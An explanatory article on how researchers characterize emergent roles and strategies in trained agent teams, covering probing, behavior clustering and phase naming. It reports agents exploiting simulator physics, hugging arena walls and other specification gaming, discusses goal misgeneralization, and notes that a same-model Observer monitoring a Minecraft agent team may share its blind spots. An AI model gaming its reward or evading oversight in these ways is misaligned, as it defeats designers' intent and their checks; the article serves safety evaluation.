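# Methods for characterizing emergent roles and strategies in trained agent teams

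## What it means to characterize a trained team

When several artificial agents learn a task together, they often divide the work and coordinate in ways that nobody programmed. Characterizing such a team means describing the roles its members play and the strategies they follow once training is over. Researchers have done this for robot swarms, video game players, simulated drones and, more recently, groups of language-model agents that write programs and message one another. Someone has to decide whether the team is fit to use, and they can't tell from the code alone because the team's behavior depends on learned parameters, often millions of them.

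### How a team learns

Most of these teams learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. An agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, and a trajectory is the record of states and actions in an episode. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. A training run is one complete training process from one random start, and two runs of the same program can produce different behavior.

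*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) illustrates the scale of this work. Gavin and Bronz used 10 billion simulation steps to train three simulated drones with nets to catch a fourth that dodges. They then ran 10,000 episodes for every pairing of pursuers and evader they wanted to compare.

A team's opponents usually come from the training itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. Gavin and Bronz used a variant with two sides. Whenever one side did well enough against every stored opponent, they froze a snapshot of its policy, added it to a pool, and switched to training the other side. The learner faced the latest opponent in half of the episodes and one drawn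 from the pool in the other half, with the draw weighted toward the hardest opponents. What a team learns therefore depends on which opponents it met, and it may respond to an unfamiliar one in ways that never came up in training.

The members of a team often run on a shared policy, one network that controls all of them while each acts on its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes this down compactly. Let h₁ be everything the first agent has observed and done so far, and π₁(a₁ | h₁) the probability that it then takes action a₁. For three agents, the joint policy is the product

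π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × π₃(a₃ | h₃).

With a shared policy, the three factors are the same function and only the histories differ. Identical drones can still end up doing different jobs because they start in different places and see different things. Training may use more information than these histories contain. Gavin and Bronz gave the exact position of every drone to a second network, which estimates how well things are going, and then left that network out of the finished system. Sharing a policy isn't essential. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) found that hide-and-seek agents with separate networks went through the same stages of behavior but needed more training data.

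### Roles, strategies and what counts as unwanted

A role is a stable pattern of behavior that distinguishes one member's part in the team from another's. A strategy is a joint pattern of behavior by which the team pursues its reward. Either is emergent if training produced it without anyone programming it or rewarding it directly. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, each simulated prey animal loses a point when a predator touches it and receives a small penalty for moving. The reward includes no term for other prey, yet the prey learn to line up and herd.

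A team of language-model agents is a borderline case of a trained team. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four copies of a general-purpose coding agent that were told to defeat the final monster, a dragon, in the building and survival game Minecraft. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labor and another answered with a different plan. Soon one was gathering food while others mined diamonds, made tools and prepared a portal. The researchers had not assigned these roles. They formed within a single 27-hour episode, however, and the agents had not learned them through reward in this game.

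An unwanted strategy is one that the designers would forbid if they knew of it, whether or not it earns reward. Gavin and Bronz's evading drone soon learned to stay close to the arena walls, where the pursuers tended not to follow because they risked penalties. The designers then penalized the evader for going there. The Minecraft agents are a less clear case. At one point they all jumped into the void on purpose, so that the empty region would unload and a stuck dragon would reset. Human players use the same jump as a shortcut, and the researchers present it as a legitimate tactic, but a stricter designer might have called it an exploit.

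### Three patrol drones

In a hypothetical team, three drones guard a square site with a fence on each side. Two circle the perimeter half a lap apart. A lap takes two minutes, so one of them passes each point of the fence every minute. The third waits at the gate in the middle of the south side, and its camera covers that whole side. All three share one policy. The designers count a side as guarded while every point on it has been in a drone's view within the last minute. The team's reward is the share of the four sides that are guarded, averaged over the episode, so a perfect episode scores 1.

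This team has an unwanted strategy. When there is a strong north wind and a vehicle at the gate, the two circling drones instead fly up and down the east and west sides, one on each, leaving the north side unguarded for the whole episode. Suppose this combination occurs in one episode in 1,000.

Research on real patrol robots uses much the same measures. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) describes "idleness", the time since a patroller last visited a point. Patrol teams try to keep its average or maximum low. In the paper's simulations, an attack succeeds if no patroller visits the chosen point for a fixed time, set to 30, 90 or 180 seconds. By that standard, the circling drones stop an intruder who needs 90 seconds at the north fence, but in the rare condition the same intruder could stay there all night without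 being stopped.

### Why the score does not identify the strategy

In the rare condition, the team guards three of the four sides and scores 0.75 for the episode. Its long-run average is then 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.99975, compared with 1 for a faultless team. The difference would be invisible on a reward curve, which varies by far more from one checkpoint to the next.

Training wouldn't necessarily remove it either. A policy shows *goal misgeneralization* when it stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concluded that optimizing a reward doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner,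 going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. The paper proves a general version, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If the situations that separate the two goals make up a share of training no larger than ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. For the drones that share is 0.001, so training that gets within 0.001 of the best average could well leave the north side open. The theorem shows only that this can happen and doesn't establish how often.

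A more ordinary reason to characterize a trained team is that many strategies earn the same score. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents 50 times on a task where each earns reward by climbing any of three equally distant hills. They plotted the agents' paths from two runs with similar final rewards and found that two of the three agents had learned to behave differently in the two runs. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues for borrowing methods from the study of animal and human behavior. It calls this pattern equifinality, which means reaching the same endpoint by different routes. One of its examples is a robot controller that can only switch its motors fully on or off. The controller matches conventional ones on standard benchmarks but can wreck a physical machine.

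Win rates have the same defect. The net-carrying drones caught their strongest evader in 88.4% of episodes, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they surrounded it, chased it in turns or cornered it. They sometimes push the evader toward the invisible boundary it has learned to avoid, then catch it as it turns back. This works because of the penalty the designers added. A real intruder would not be reluctant to cross that boundary, so the tactic might be of very little use against one.

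Reporting the score from the worst episode instead of the average would reveal the patrol drones' failure, provided the test included a north wind and a vehicle at the gate at the same time. If the simulator never produces that combination, any score calculated from its episodes will be perfect.

### Three claims about a team

People who characterize a team may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

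A *descriptive claim* has the form "the team does A, B and C". For example, Gavin and Bronz report that one pursuer speeds ahead for a first attempt while two others approach more slowly, ready for a second. One recorded episode is enough to show that this happens, and a count over many episodes shows how often.

The *causal claim* is that the team behaves as it does because of X. Gavin and Bronz found that their pursuers seldom encircle the evader, and they offer two plausible but conjectural explanations. The pursuers may have learned to attack directly because early evaders were clumsy, and then kept doing so. Or the evader's zone may be so small that the pursuers don't need to surround it. Training again with a larger zone would be a fair test of the second explanation.

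To explain herding in their trained prey, Mi and colleagues retrained policies with parts of the input masked, and treated an input as critical if herding collapsed without it. Strictly, this shows what a policy needs in order to learn herding, because the retrained network is not the original one. They also examined the original policy directly by placing a virtual animal, invisible to the others, at each point on the map and computing what the policy would do there.

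The difference matters for the patrol team, whose third drone waits at the gate. The drone may be guarding the gate, or it may have learned to do nothing useful while the other two earn the reward. Footage of it hovering there is consistent with both explanations. Researchers call an agent that does the latter a lazy agent. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) describes earlier work that found such agents by intervening on the concepts behind each agent's actions.

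The *exclusion claim*, "it does nothing else", is the one a safety case needs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. For a team, the argument has to hold for the whole group. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out such requirements for robots that run a public cloakroom. One is that fewer than 10% of the swarm may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. The equivalent for the patrol drones would be that no side of the fence ever goes unguarded. Harmless extra habits don't matter here, so "no unwanted strategy" would do in place of "nothing else". This helps less than it might seem to, because designers can't list in advance everything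 they would forbid.

It is also the hardest of the three to support. One trajectory can establish that a team does something, but the exclusion claim covers every situation the team could meet. By Amato's counting formula, an agent with only two possible observations can have (2¹⁰ − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1,023 different observation histories over ten steps. A policy may act well after 1,022 of them and badly after the other one. A real drone has far more than two possible readings and flies for far more than ten steps. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behavioral tests measure behavior only under the conditions of the test. Statistics can partly answer how strongly a clean test of a given size supports the exclusion claim.

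Safety engineers rarely conclude that a system is safe just because it passed its tests. Feakins and colleagues point to aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one step among many. They criticize safety cases for advanced AI for relying too heavily on developers having found nothing wrong. This problem is worse for a trained team, because its designers never chose its strategy.

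The researchers make a modest exclusion claim about the Minecraft run. A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the game and flagged no specification gaming (exploiting flaws in the task or its evaluation), and the researchers found no safety incidents when they reviewed the logs. The record is unusually complete, with all 2,783 programs, their output and the chat. But the Observer ran on the same model as the players and may share their blind spots, and the log covers only one run in one randomly generated world.

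### The evidence available

Seven kinds of evidence recur in this field:

- Watching means replaying episodes and naming what happens, which is how Gavin and Bronz found their first attacker and its two followers.
- Statistics count events that someone has defined beforehand, as in *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), where trained attackers used a flanking move in over 94% of episodes.
- Behavior clusters are groups of trajectories, or pieces of them, that an algorithm judges similar, and a person then has to work out what each group has in common.
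- A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a given fact, such as whether a vehicle is at the gate, from an agent's internal state.
- New tasks, or transfer tests, reveal which skills a trained agent carries over to a situation it did not train on.
- Interventions change one thing, perhaps removing a drone or masking an input, and compare what the team does with and without the change.
- Transcripts exist mainly for language-model agents, whose messages, programs and written reasoning investigators can read and check against what the agents did.

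## Clustering play and probing memory in Capture the Flag (2018)

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that play Capture the Flag, two against two, in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. This early study applied both clustering and probing to the same trained team, and it recorded what happened when professional players looked for a weakness. DeepMind released the study as a preprint in 2018, and *Science* published it in May 2019.

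### How the agents learned

A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home, provided its own team's flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it was carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The dropped flag counts as stray until someone touches it. A game lasts five minutes. The map changes from game to game and is either an indoor maze that a program generates for that game or one of 1,000 hilly landscapes.

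Each agent sees only its own 84-by-84-pixel view of the game. Fifteen times a second, it picks one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It can't send messages to its teammate. DeepMind trained 30 agents together, each with its own network, for about 450,000 games per agent. Each game had four players of similar skill, all drawn from these 30 agents. Occasionally the training program compared two agents and overwrote the weaker with a copy of the stronger.

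One win or loss every five minutes is too little feedback to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward, a set of weights on 13 events such as picking up a flag. These weights were adjusted during training to win more games. Because the designers chose neither the agents' strategies nor the exact rewards behind them, it is more necessary than usual to describe the agents' behavior after training.

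In a tournament with 40 human players on unfamiliar maps, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans.

### From recorded games to a fingerprint

To find out how the agents played, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analyzed. In each game, two copies of the agent, sharing one policy, played against two scripted bots of medium skill. The researchers cut the games into two-second segments of 30 steps each, which gives 150 segments per player per game.

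They described each step with 56 yes-or-no features taken from the game engine. Some record which of four kinds of room the player is in (home base, opponents' base, corridor or empty room), who is visible or in the same room, and whether the other players, the bases and the flags are within a set distance. Others record the status of each flag, events such as a tag or a capture, and whether the player is waiting to reappear. Each segment is therefore a grid of 30 × 56 = 1,680 zeros and ones.

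Grids of that size are hard to compare directly, because two segments of the same maneuver may differ in hundreds of entries if one starts half a second later. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses the data and a decoder network that reconstructs it. Both networks were recurrent, meaning they process the 30 steps in order and retain information from earlier steps. The encoder turned each segment into a latent vector of 128 numbers. Training penalized poor reconstructions and latent vectors that strayed far from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Segments with similar content tend to have latent vectors that are close together.

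The clustering itself used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the latent vectors as draws from a fixed number of bell-shaped clouds. With 32 clouds, the probability density of a latent vector z is

p(z) = w₁N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w₃₂N(z; μ₃₂, Σ₃₂),

where wₖ is the share of segments that belong to cloud k, μₖ its center and Σₖ its spread. The researchers fitted this model to 400,000 latent vectors and treated each cloud as a behavior cluster. A segment belongs to the cloud most likely to have produced it. The researchers then gave clusters names such as "home base defence".

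Counting how often each cluster occurs over many games gives a histogram with 32 bars, which the paper calls a behavioral fingerprint. The researchers compared fingerprints by their Hellinger distance. For two fingerprints with shares pₖ and qₖ, it is

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σₖ √(pₖqₖ)),

which is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for fingerprints with no cluster in common. Suppose one player divides its time equally between attack and defense. Its distance from a player who divides it 60 to 40 is about 0.07, and from one who divides it 90 to 10 about 0.32.

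### What the clusters contained

Many of the clusters matched tactics that human players know. In opponent base camping, for example, an agent waits in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. The researchers saw this in agents whose network had a fast part that updated at every step and a slow part that updated every few steps, but not in agents trained without the slow part. Like the retraining experiments of Mi and colleagues, this comparison shows what agents needed in order to learn the tactic, not what triggers it in a game.

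The fingerprints also changed during training. Following a teammate became very common about halfway through and then mostly disappeared. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's public account of the work, attribute the decline to agents learning to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This is plausible, since two players in the same place cover less ground, but they describe no experiment that tests it. Defense of the home base came back toward the end of training, as the agents' internal penalty for enemy captures doubled. The larger penalty may explain the change, which could be tested by training again with the penalty held fixed.

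Measured by Hellinger distance, human play was most similar to the agent's play after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. The agents had overtaken strong human players at around 180,000 games, so agents and humans played most alike when they were about equally good. Over the remaining 250,000 games, the agents moved further from human habits, and a human observer's intuitions are least reliable for this later play.

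The method is useful for finding out what a team has learned. It found tactics without a predefined list and showed that one of them appeared and then disappeared during training, which nobody could have learned from the final checkpoint. The descriptive claims hold up well.

### Probing the network's memory

Clusters describe what agents do. To find out what information the agents carried, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which makes 200 features. For every feature they trained a probe by logistic regression. If h is the list of activations in the network's recurrent memory, the probe estimates the probability of a "yes" as

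P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The agent's own network stays as it was. The data were 4.5 million game situations, and the researchers tested each probe on episodes it had not trained on.

For the feature "both flags are stray", the probe achieved an area under the ROC curve of 91% on the full agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained by self-play. This measure is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when both flags are stray than to a random moment when they are not. Random guessing would get 50%. The measure suits rare situations because a probe that always answered "no" could be highly accurate but would still get only 50%.

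Probes on earlier checkpoints showed that facts about the agent's own base became readable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. Single neurons came to represent some facts. After 45,000 games, the network used many neurons to represent that a teammate held the flag, and by about 200,000 games one neuron was active if and only if a teammate held it.

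### Whether the policy uses what a probe finds

The 91% score supports the claim that the agent's activations contain the information that both flags are stray, but not that the agent acts on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language processing, points out that the probe and the original network are trained separately, on different tasks. A good score therefore shows a correlation between the activations and the fact being probed, but does not show whether the network's own output depends on that fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, repeats the warning and notes that a network can hold leftover information that later steps never use.

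In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary text. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word representations, and it fell to about 61% when networks of the same type started from random ones. The Capture the Flag agents had no pretrained representations, so the effect may well be weaker for them. But in synthetic tests, probes also recovered a property well above chance when it was pure noise with respect to the task.

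A direct way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to erase that information and measure the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a probe, erased the directions in the activations that it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. Probes could read a word's detailed part of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and erasing it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Probes could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.2%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property reduced word-prediction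 accuracy.

Deletion can also mislead in the other direction, by making information look unused when the network relies on it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that erasing the label a network was supposed to output had little effect on its performance. The network almost certainly used that information, so the likely explanation is that it stored the information redundantly and the procedure removed too little.

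Two studies of reinforcement learning agents edited the decoded information instead of erasing it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read from an agent's network where it was going to walk and push boxes in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then added the probe's own weights to the activations, in effect writing in a plan to take a longer path. The agent clearly used what the probe had found in the last layer, where this edit made it solve the puzzle by the longer path in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random weights of similar size.

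Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, found less consistent results in agents that must track a hidden state to earn a reward. On one task the state was easy to decode, and Allchin edited it in agents from five training runs of the same program. The edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the five runs, it did no better than random edits. The result of even a careful causal test on one trained agent may therefore not hold for another.

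Jaderberg and colleagues traced which pixels most affected the agent's estimate of how the game was going, and these included the flags and other players. They report no experiment in which they changed a decoded fact inside the network to see whether the agent's play changed. They compared their probes with probes of an untrained network, which is one of the controls Belinkov recommends. This guards against attributing information to training when a network with random weights would also preserve it.

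A more basic limit on using probes to find an unwanted strategy is that, as Belinkov notes, the researcher has to choose the property before training the probe. The three patrol drones, for example, leave the north fence open when a strong north wind coincides with a vehicle at the gate. Probes might show almost perfectly that each drone's network encodes the wind and the vehicle, but a competent patrol policy would probably encode both too. A probe for whether the drone is about to abandon the north side would be revealing, but nobody would think to train one without already suspecting that it was.

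### Six hours on one map

DeepMind also asked two professional games testers to find ways of beating a fixed pair of agents. The testers played as a team, could talk to each other, and began on a single, particularly complex map that the agents had never trained on. After six hours of practice they won consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and timed their flag captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

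The main text of the preprint gives the testers' 25% win rate and mentions their twelve hours of practice, but the fixed-map result is in the supplement. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, pointed out that the Science paper also omitted that result. DeepMind later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to human reaction times, and Jaderberg and colleagues report that the testers won 30% of games against them.

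The agents had a regular habit that lost them games. Two people found it in an afternoon, but nothing in the published clusters had indicated it. The habit was more a weakness than an unwanted strategy in the strict sense, and the researchers never presented their clusters as a search for weaknesses. Still, a description of the team's behavior should include regularities in how it moves. A reader who took all 32 clusters as a complete account of the team would have missed a habit that decided matches.

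The testers had an advantage over the clustering because they kept the map fixed, so the agents' habits could repeat recognizably, and because they were motivated to find any pattern that would help them win. Researchers can now train adversary policies to find such patterns.

### What the clusters could hide

The choice of features alone would have hidden the routes, because none of the 56 features records where on the map a player is. Detours through the eastern and western corridors can produce the same sequence of "corridor" and "empty room", leaving the encoder and any later clustering algorithm with no way to distinguish them. The researchers had good reason to leave positions out, since coordinates on one generated map mean nothing on the next. But elsewhere in the paper they print heat maps of where agents went on a particular map, and a similar heat map for the testers' map might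 have shown the preferred routes.

The clustering data is also limited because the agents played only against one type of scripted bot, which the fully trained agents beat almost every time. The recordings would therefore show little of how they play when a strong opponent has them in trouble.

Two-second windows suit a tag or a grab for the flag. A patrol drone's two-minute lap would fill 60 of them, and nearly all would show a drone flying along a fence. So would the windows from the bad episodes. The problem in those episodes is that no drone visits the north side from start to finish, which a two-second window can't show. The histogram also discards the order of the segments, so a team that defends first and attacks later gets the same result as one that does the reverse. Each segment centers on a single player. It records whether the teammate is near or in view but includes little about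 what a distant teammate is doing, which is where a division of labor would appear.

The researchers chose the number 32 themselves, and biologists who use similar methods on animals have also had difficulty deciding how many categories to use. (Models of mouse behavior inspired the Capture the Flag method.) *From eye to AI* (2025), a review of research on rodents, asks whether a system should report one behavior called "attack" or three called "lunge", "bite" and "chase", a question that no fact about the mouse settles. *LISBET* (2023) warns that fixing the number of classes in advance can produce too many or too few, and instead chooses the number by measuring how well the groups separate. Even then, several of its groups corresponded to a single behavior that human observers had labeled. In *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis* (2026), two of the methods tested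 on trios of mice also split behavior over time, repeatedly switching between clusters within what human labelers had marked as one continuous behavior.

Merging a rare behavior into a common one is worse for safety than splitting a common one, and a fixed number of clusters makes such merging likely. If one in 1,000 of the drones' episodes is bad, a sample of 400,000 segments would contain about 400 from bad episodes, while the average cluster in a set of 32 holds 12,500. A mixture model fits the data only slightly better if it gives those 400 segments their own cluster, especially when they look like ordinary flight along a fence. *A study of animal action segmentation algorithms* (2024) makes the general point that unsupervised methods can't guarantee accurate clusters for the behaviors a user cares about most.

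Even if the rare behavior got its own cluster, it would change the team's fingerprint by a Hellinger distance of only about 0.02, less than a third of the distance between the players who split their time 50 to 50 and 60 to 40. An analyst who compared fingerprints only by distance would probably miss it. Watching the recordings in the smallest clusters would give the analyst a better chance of noticing it, although a two-second clip of a drone over the east fence looks normal. Later methods that cluster whole trajectories at least preserve the full episode.

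## Naming the phases of a team's strategy (2019 onward)

The simplest way to describe a trained team is to watch whole episodes and name what happens. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI did this with agents that played hide-and-seek and listed six phases. Several later studies have reused parts of that list.

### The game

Two teams of one to three agents play in a simulated square arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change between episodes. The hiders try to stay out of the seekers' sight. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only when they are within a 135-degree cone and nothing blocks the view.

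An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward. At each later step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. There is no explicit reward for using boxes or ramps. One shared policy controls both teams, and each agent's observations include its team.

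### Six phases

At first, the hiders simply ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to the fort and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders had learned ramp defense, dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation phase and locking them there.

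The fifth phase, "box surfing", appeared after a total of 380 million episodes. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp onto the box and rides it to the fort. This works because agents move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground, and a box moves with an agent that stands on it and holds it. In the sixth phase, the hiders locked all the boxes before building their fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which draws on interviews with the researchers, puts this phase at 458 million episodes.

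### How the researchers identified the phases

Baker and colleagues watched the agents play and matched what they saw to statistics on how far any box or ramp moved and how many of each the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and of the episode. Fort building is easy to see in the curves of these statistics, because hiders suddenly move and lock many more boxes during preparation. Box surfing produces only a slight increase in box movement after preparation, so someone who saw only the curves would have had little reason to suspect that seekers were riding on boxes.

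The researchers raise objections of their own to such numbers. A flat reward can mean that both teams are improving evenly or that neither is improving. Elo, the rating system used in chess, can show that a policy beats its predecessors, but not whether it has found a new strategy or improved an old one. The distance a box moves leaves out its direction, and good statistics become harder to design as environments grow. They expected watching to become impractical too, and proposed testing agents on five new tasks instead. (Others later re-analyzed hide-and-seek play by clustering it.)

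The paper gives no numerical rule for when a phase begins, and its own figures differ slightly. Its description of the phases places ramp defense at about 110 million episodes, while its experiment on the scale of training gives 132.3 million for the default settings. The difference hardly matters here, but it shows that phases are only loosely tied to specific points in training.

### Evidence that the hiders divided the work

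When hiders build a fort, they often each bring a box. During the preparation phase, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign of divided labor.

These gains are modest. If one hider locks 4 boxes, a team of two locks 5 and a team of three about 5.4, so each hider locks fewer as the team grows. This may be partly because some arenas contain only a few boxes. Adding hiders clearly helps, but hiders that ignored one another and locked whatever was nearest might do just as well. Comparing the trained teams with such hiders would settle whether they do.

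One recorded episode in a simpler arena is better evidence of coordination. One hider pulled the ramp into a room while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate.

### The two phases nobody expected

Baker and colleagues had believed that ramp defense, the fourth phase, would be the last. According to Quanta Magazine, the first four phases did not surprise them. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker said of box surfing. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

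The researchers had designed the game, including the rule that makes surfing possible, and had watched the agents for 110 million episodes. Surfing emerged after another 270 million episodes, more than twice the training up to that point. During that time, a list of four phases could have described every checkpoint accurately but been little help in predicting what the agents would do next.

This surprise was about what further training would produce, so it doesn't show that the researchers had overlooked a strategy in a finished policy. But it does count against any exclusion claim that relies on the designers' sense of what is possible in their environment. The paper also predicts that hide-and-seek as it stands will probably not produce more than six phases, because its strategy space is bounded. That may well be right, but it relies on the same kind of judgment that had already failed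 when the researchers expected the fourth phase to be the last.

In a variant of the game, the seekers' only goal was to collect food and the hiders' was to protect it. During the preparation phase, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

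### Exploits, and phases that depend on the training

The agents also exploited small flaws in the simulation, according to OpenAI's list of surprising behaviors, reproduced by the technology news site Packt Hub. Before the designers penalized leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. Hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upward.

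None of these three behaviors is among the six phases, although they are the closest to an unwanted strategy. Some may date from earlier versions of the environment. The paper names box surfing as a phase and also mentions it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

The list of phases also depends on the training conditions. With random walls, all six phases appeared even when each team had one agent and every arena held seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four phases, and single agents reached only two. Some of these single hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, a strategy not on the main list. Agents trained with much smaller batches of data per update never reached ramp defense.

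### What later researchers found with the list in hand

Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, repeated the experiment with the same environment settings and policy design, and one of them had worked on the original. They report four phases, ending with locked ramps. They were testing faster training software and used the fourth phase as their end point, so their result supports the first four phases but doesn't show whether box surfing would appear again. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four phases, in a simpler arena with one box and one ramp. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, let the agents fly and still found "running and chasing" and "fort building".

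*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with pretrained agents that see rendered images, act by writing short programs and pass written lessons from one round of five games to the next. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. The researchers present three behaviors from one recorded run and match them to the 2019 milestones. They warn against reading the comparison as a simple gain in efficiency, because pretraining had already given their agents knowledge of tools and objects. The pretraining data may even have included descriptions of the original experiment.

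Agreement between these studies is some evidence that forts and ramps are natural solutions to the game. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people who know the list of behaviors will tend to look for them.

### FortAttack and the word "deceive"

In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, Deka and Sycara (2020) applied the naming method to their own game, FortAttack. Five guards defend a fort against five attackers, and every agent can shoot a laser. The attackers win if any of them reaches the fort. The guards win if they kill all the attackers or hold them off until time runs out. Each team has its own shared policy, and training took one to two days on a laptop.

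The reward rose and fell as each team overtook the other. Deka and Sycara looked at checkpoints from the peaks and troughs and named six behaviors. Random movement came first, followed by "flash laser", in which guards fire continuously in front of the fort, and "sneak", in which attackers approach from all sides. The last three were "spread and flash", "deceive" and "spread smartly". Choosing checkpoints this way is efficient, but a new strategy does not always change the reward. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock every box.

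In "deceive", most attackers advance on the right while one holds back on the left. The guards shoot at the group, and the lone attacker slips in. The footage supports this account of the movements, but the name also implies that the lone attacker waits *because* the others will draw the guards' fire. Deka and Sycara also show how much weight one guard's network gives to each attacker. The weight shifts to an attacker on the right and returns to the lone one too late. These weights are evidence about the guard, but the lone attacker may simply have learned to stay back while lasers are firing nearby. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by removing the other four attackers, or stopping the guards from shooting, and checking whether the lone attacker still waits.

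Deka and Sycara used the named attacker strategies to train a new guard policy. For each episode, they chose an attacker strategy at random from all those they had collected, and the guards' reward rose steadily instead of swinging. However, the guards trained only against strategies in that collection.

### Counting named tactics

A name is more useful when it has a definition that a computer can check. *Co-Evolving Complexity* gives such definitions for a game in which an attacker sends units down a ten-lane board and four defenders try to stop them. "Flanking" means creating units in the two leftmost and two rightmost lanes within two steps. "Tandem" means creating units in the same lane on two consecutive steps. The study trained agents 100 times, for 500 episodes each, and compared them with agents that act at random.

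| Tactic | Trained agents, share of episodes | Random agents, share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 98.2% | 6.73% |
| Flanking | 94.0% | 10.3% |
| Defenders spread out | 92.6% | 0.837% |
| Defenders focus on one lane | 81.4% | 0.548% |

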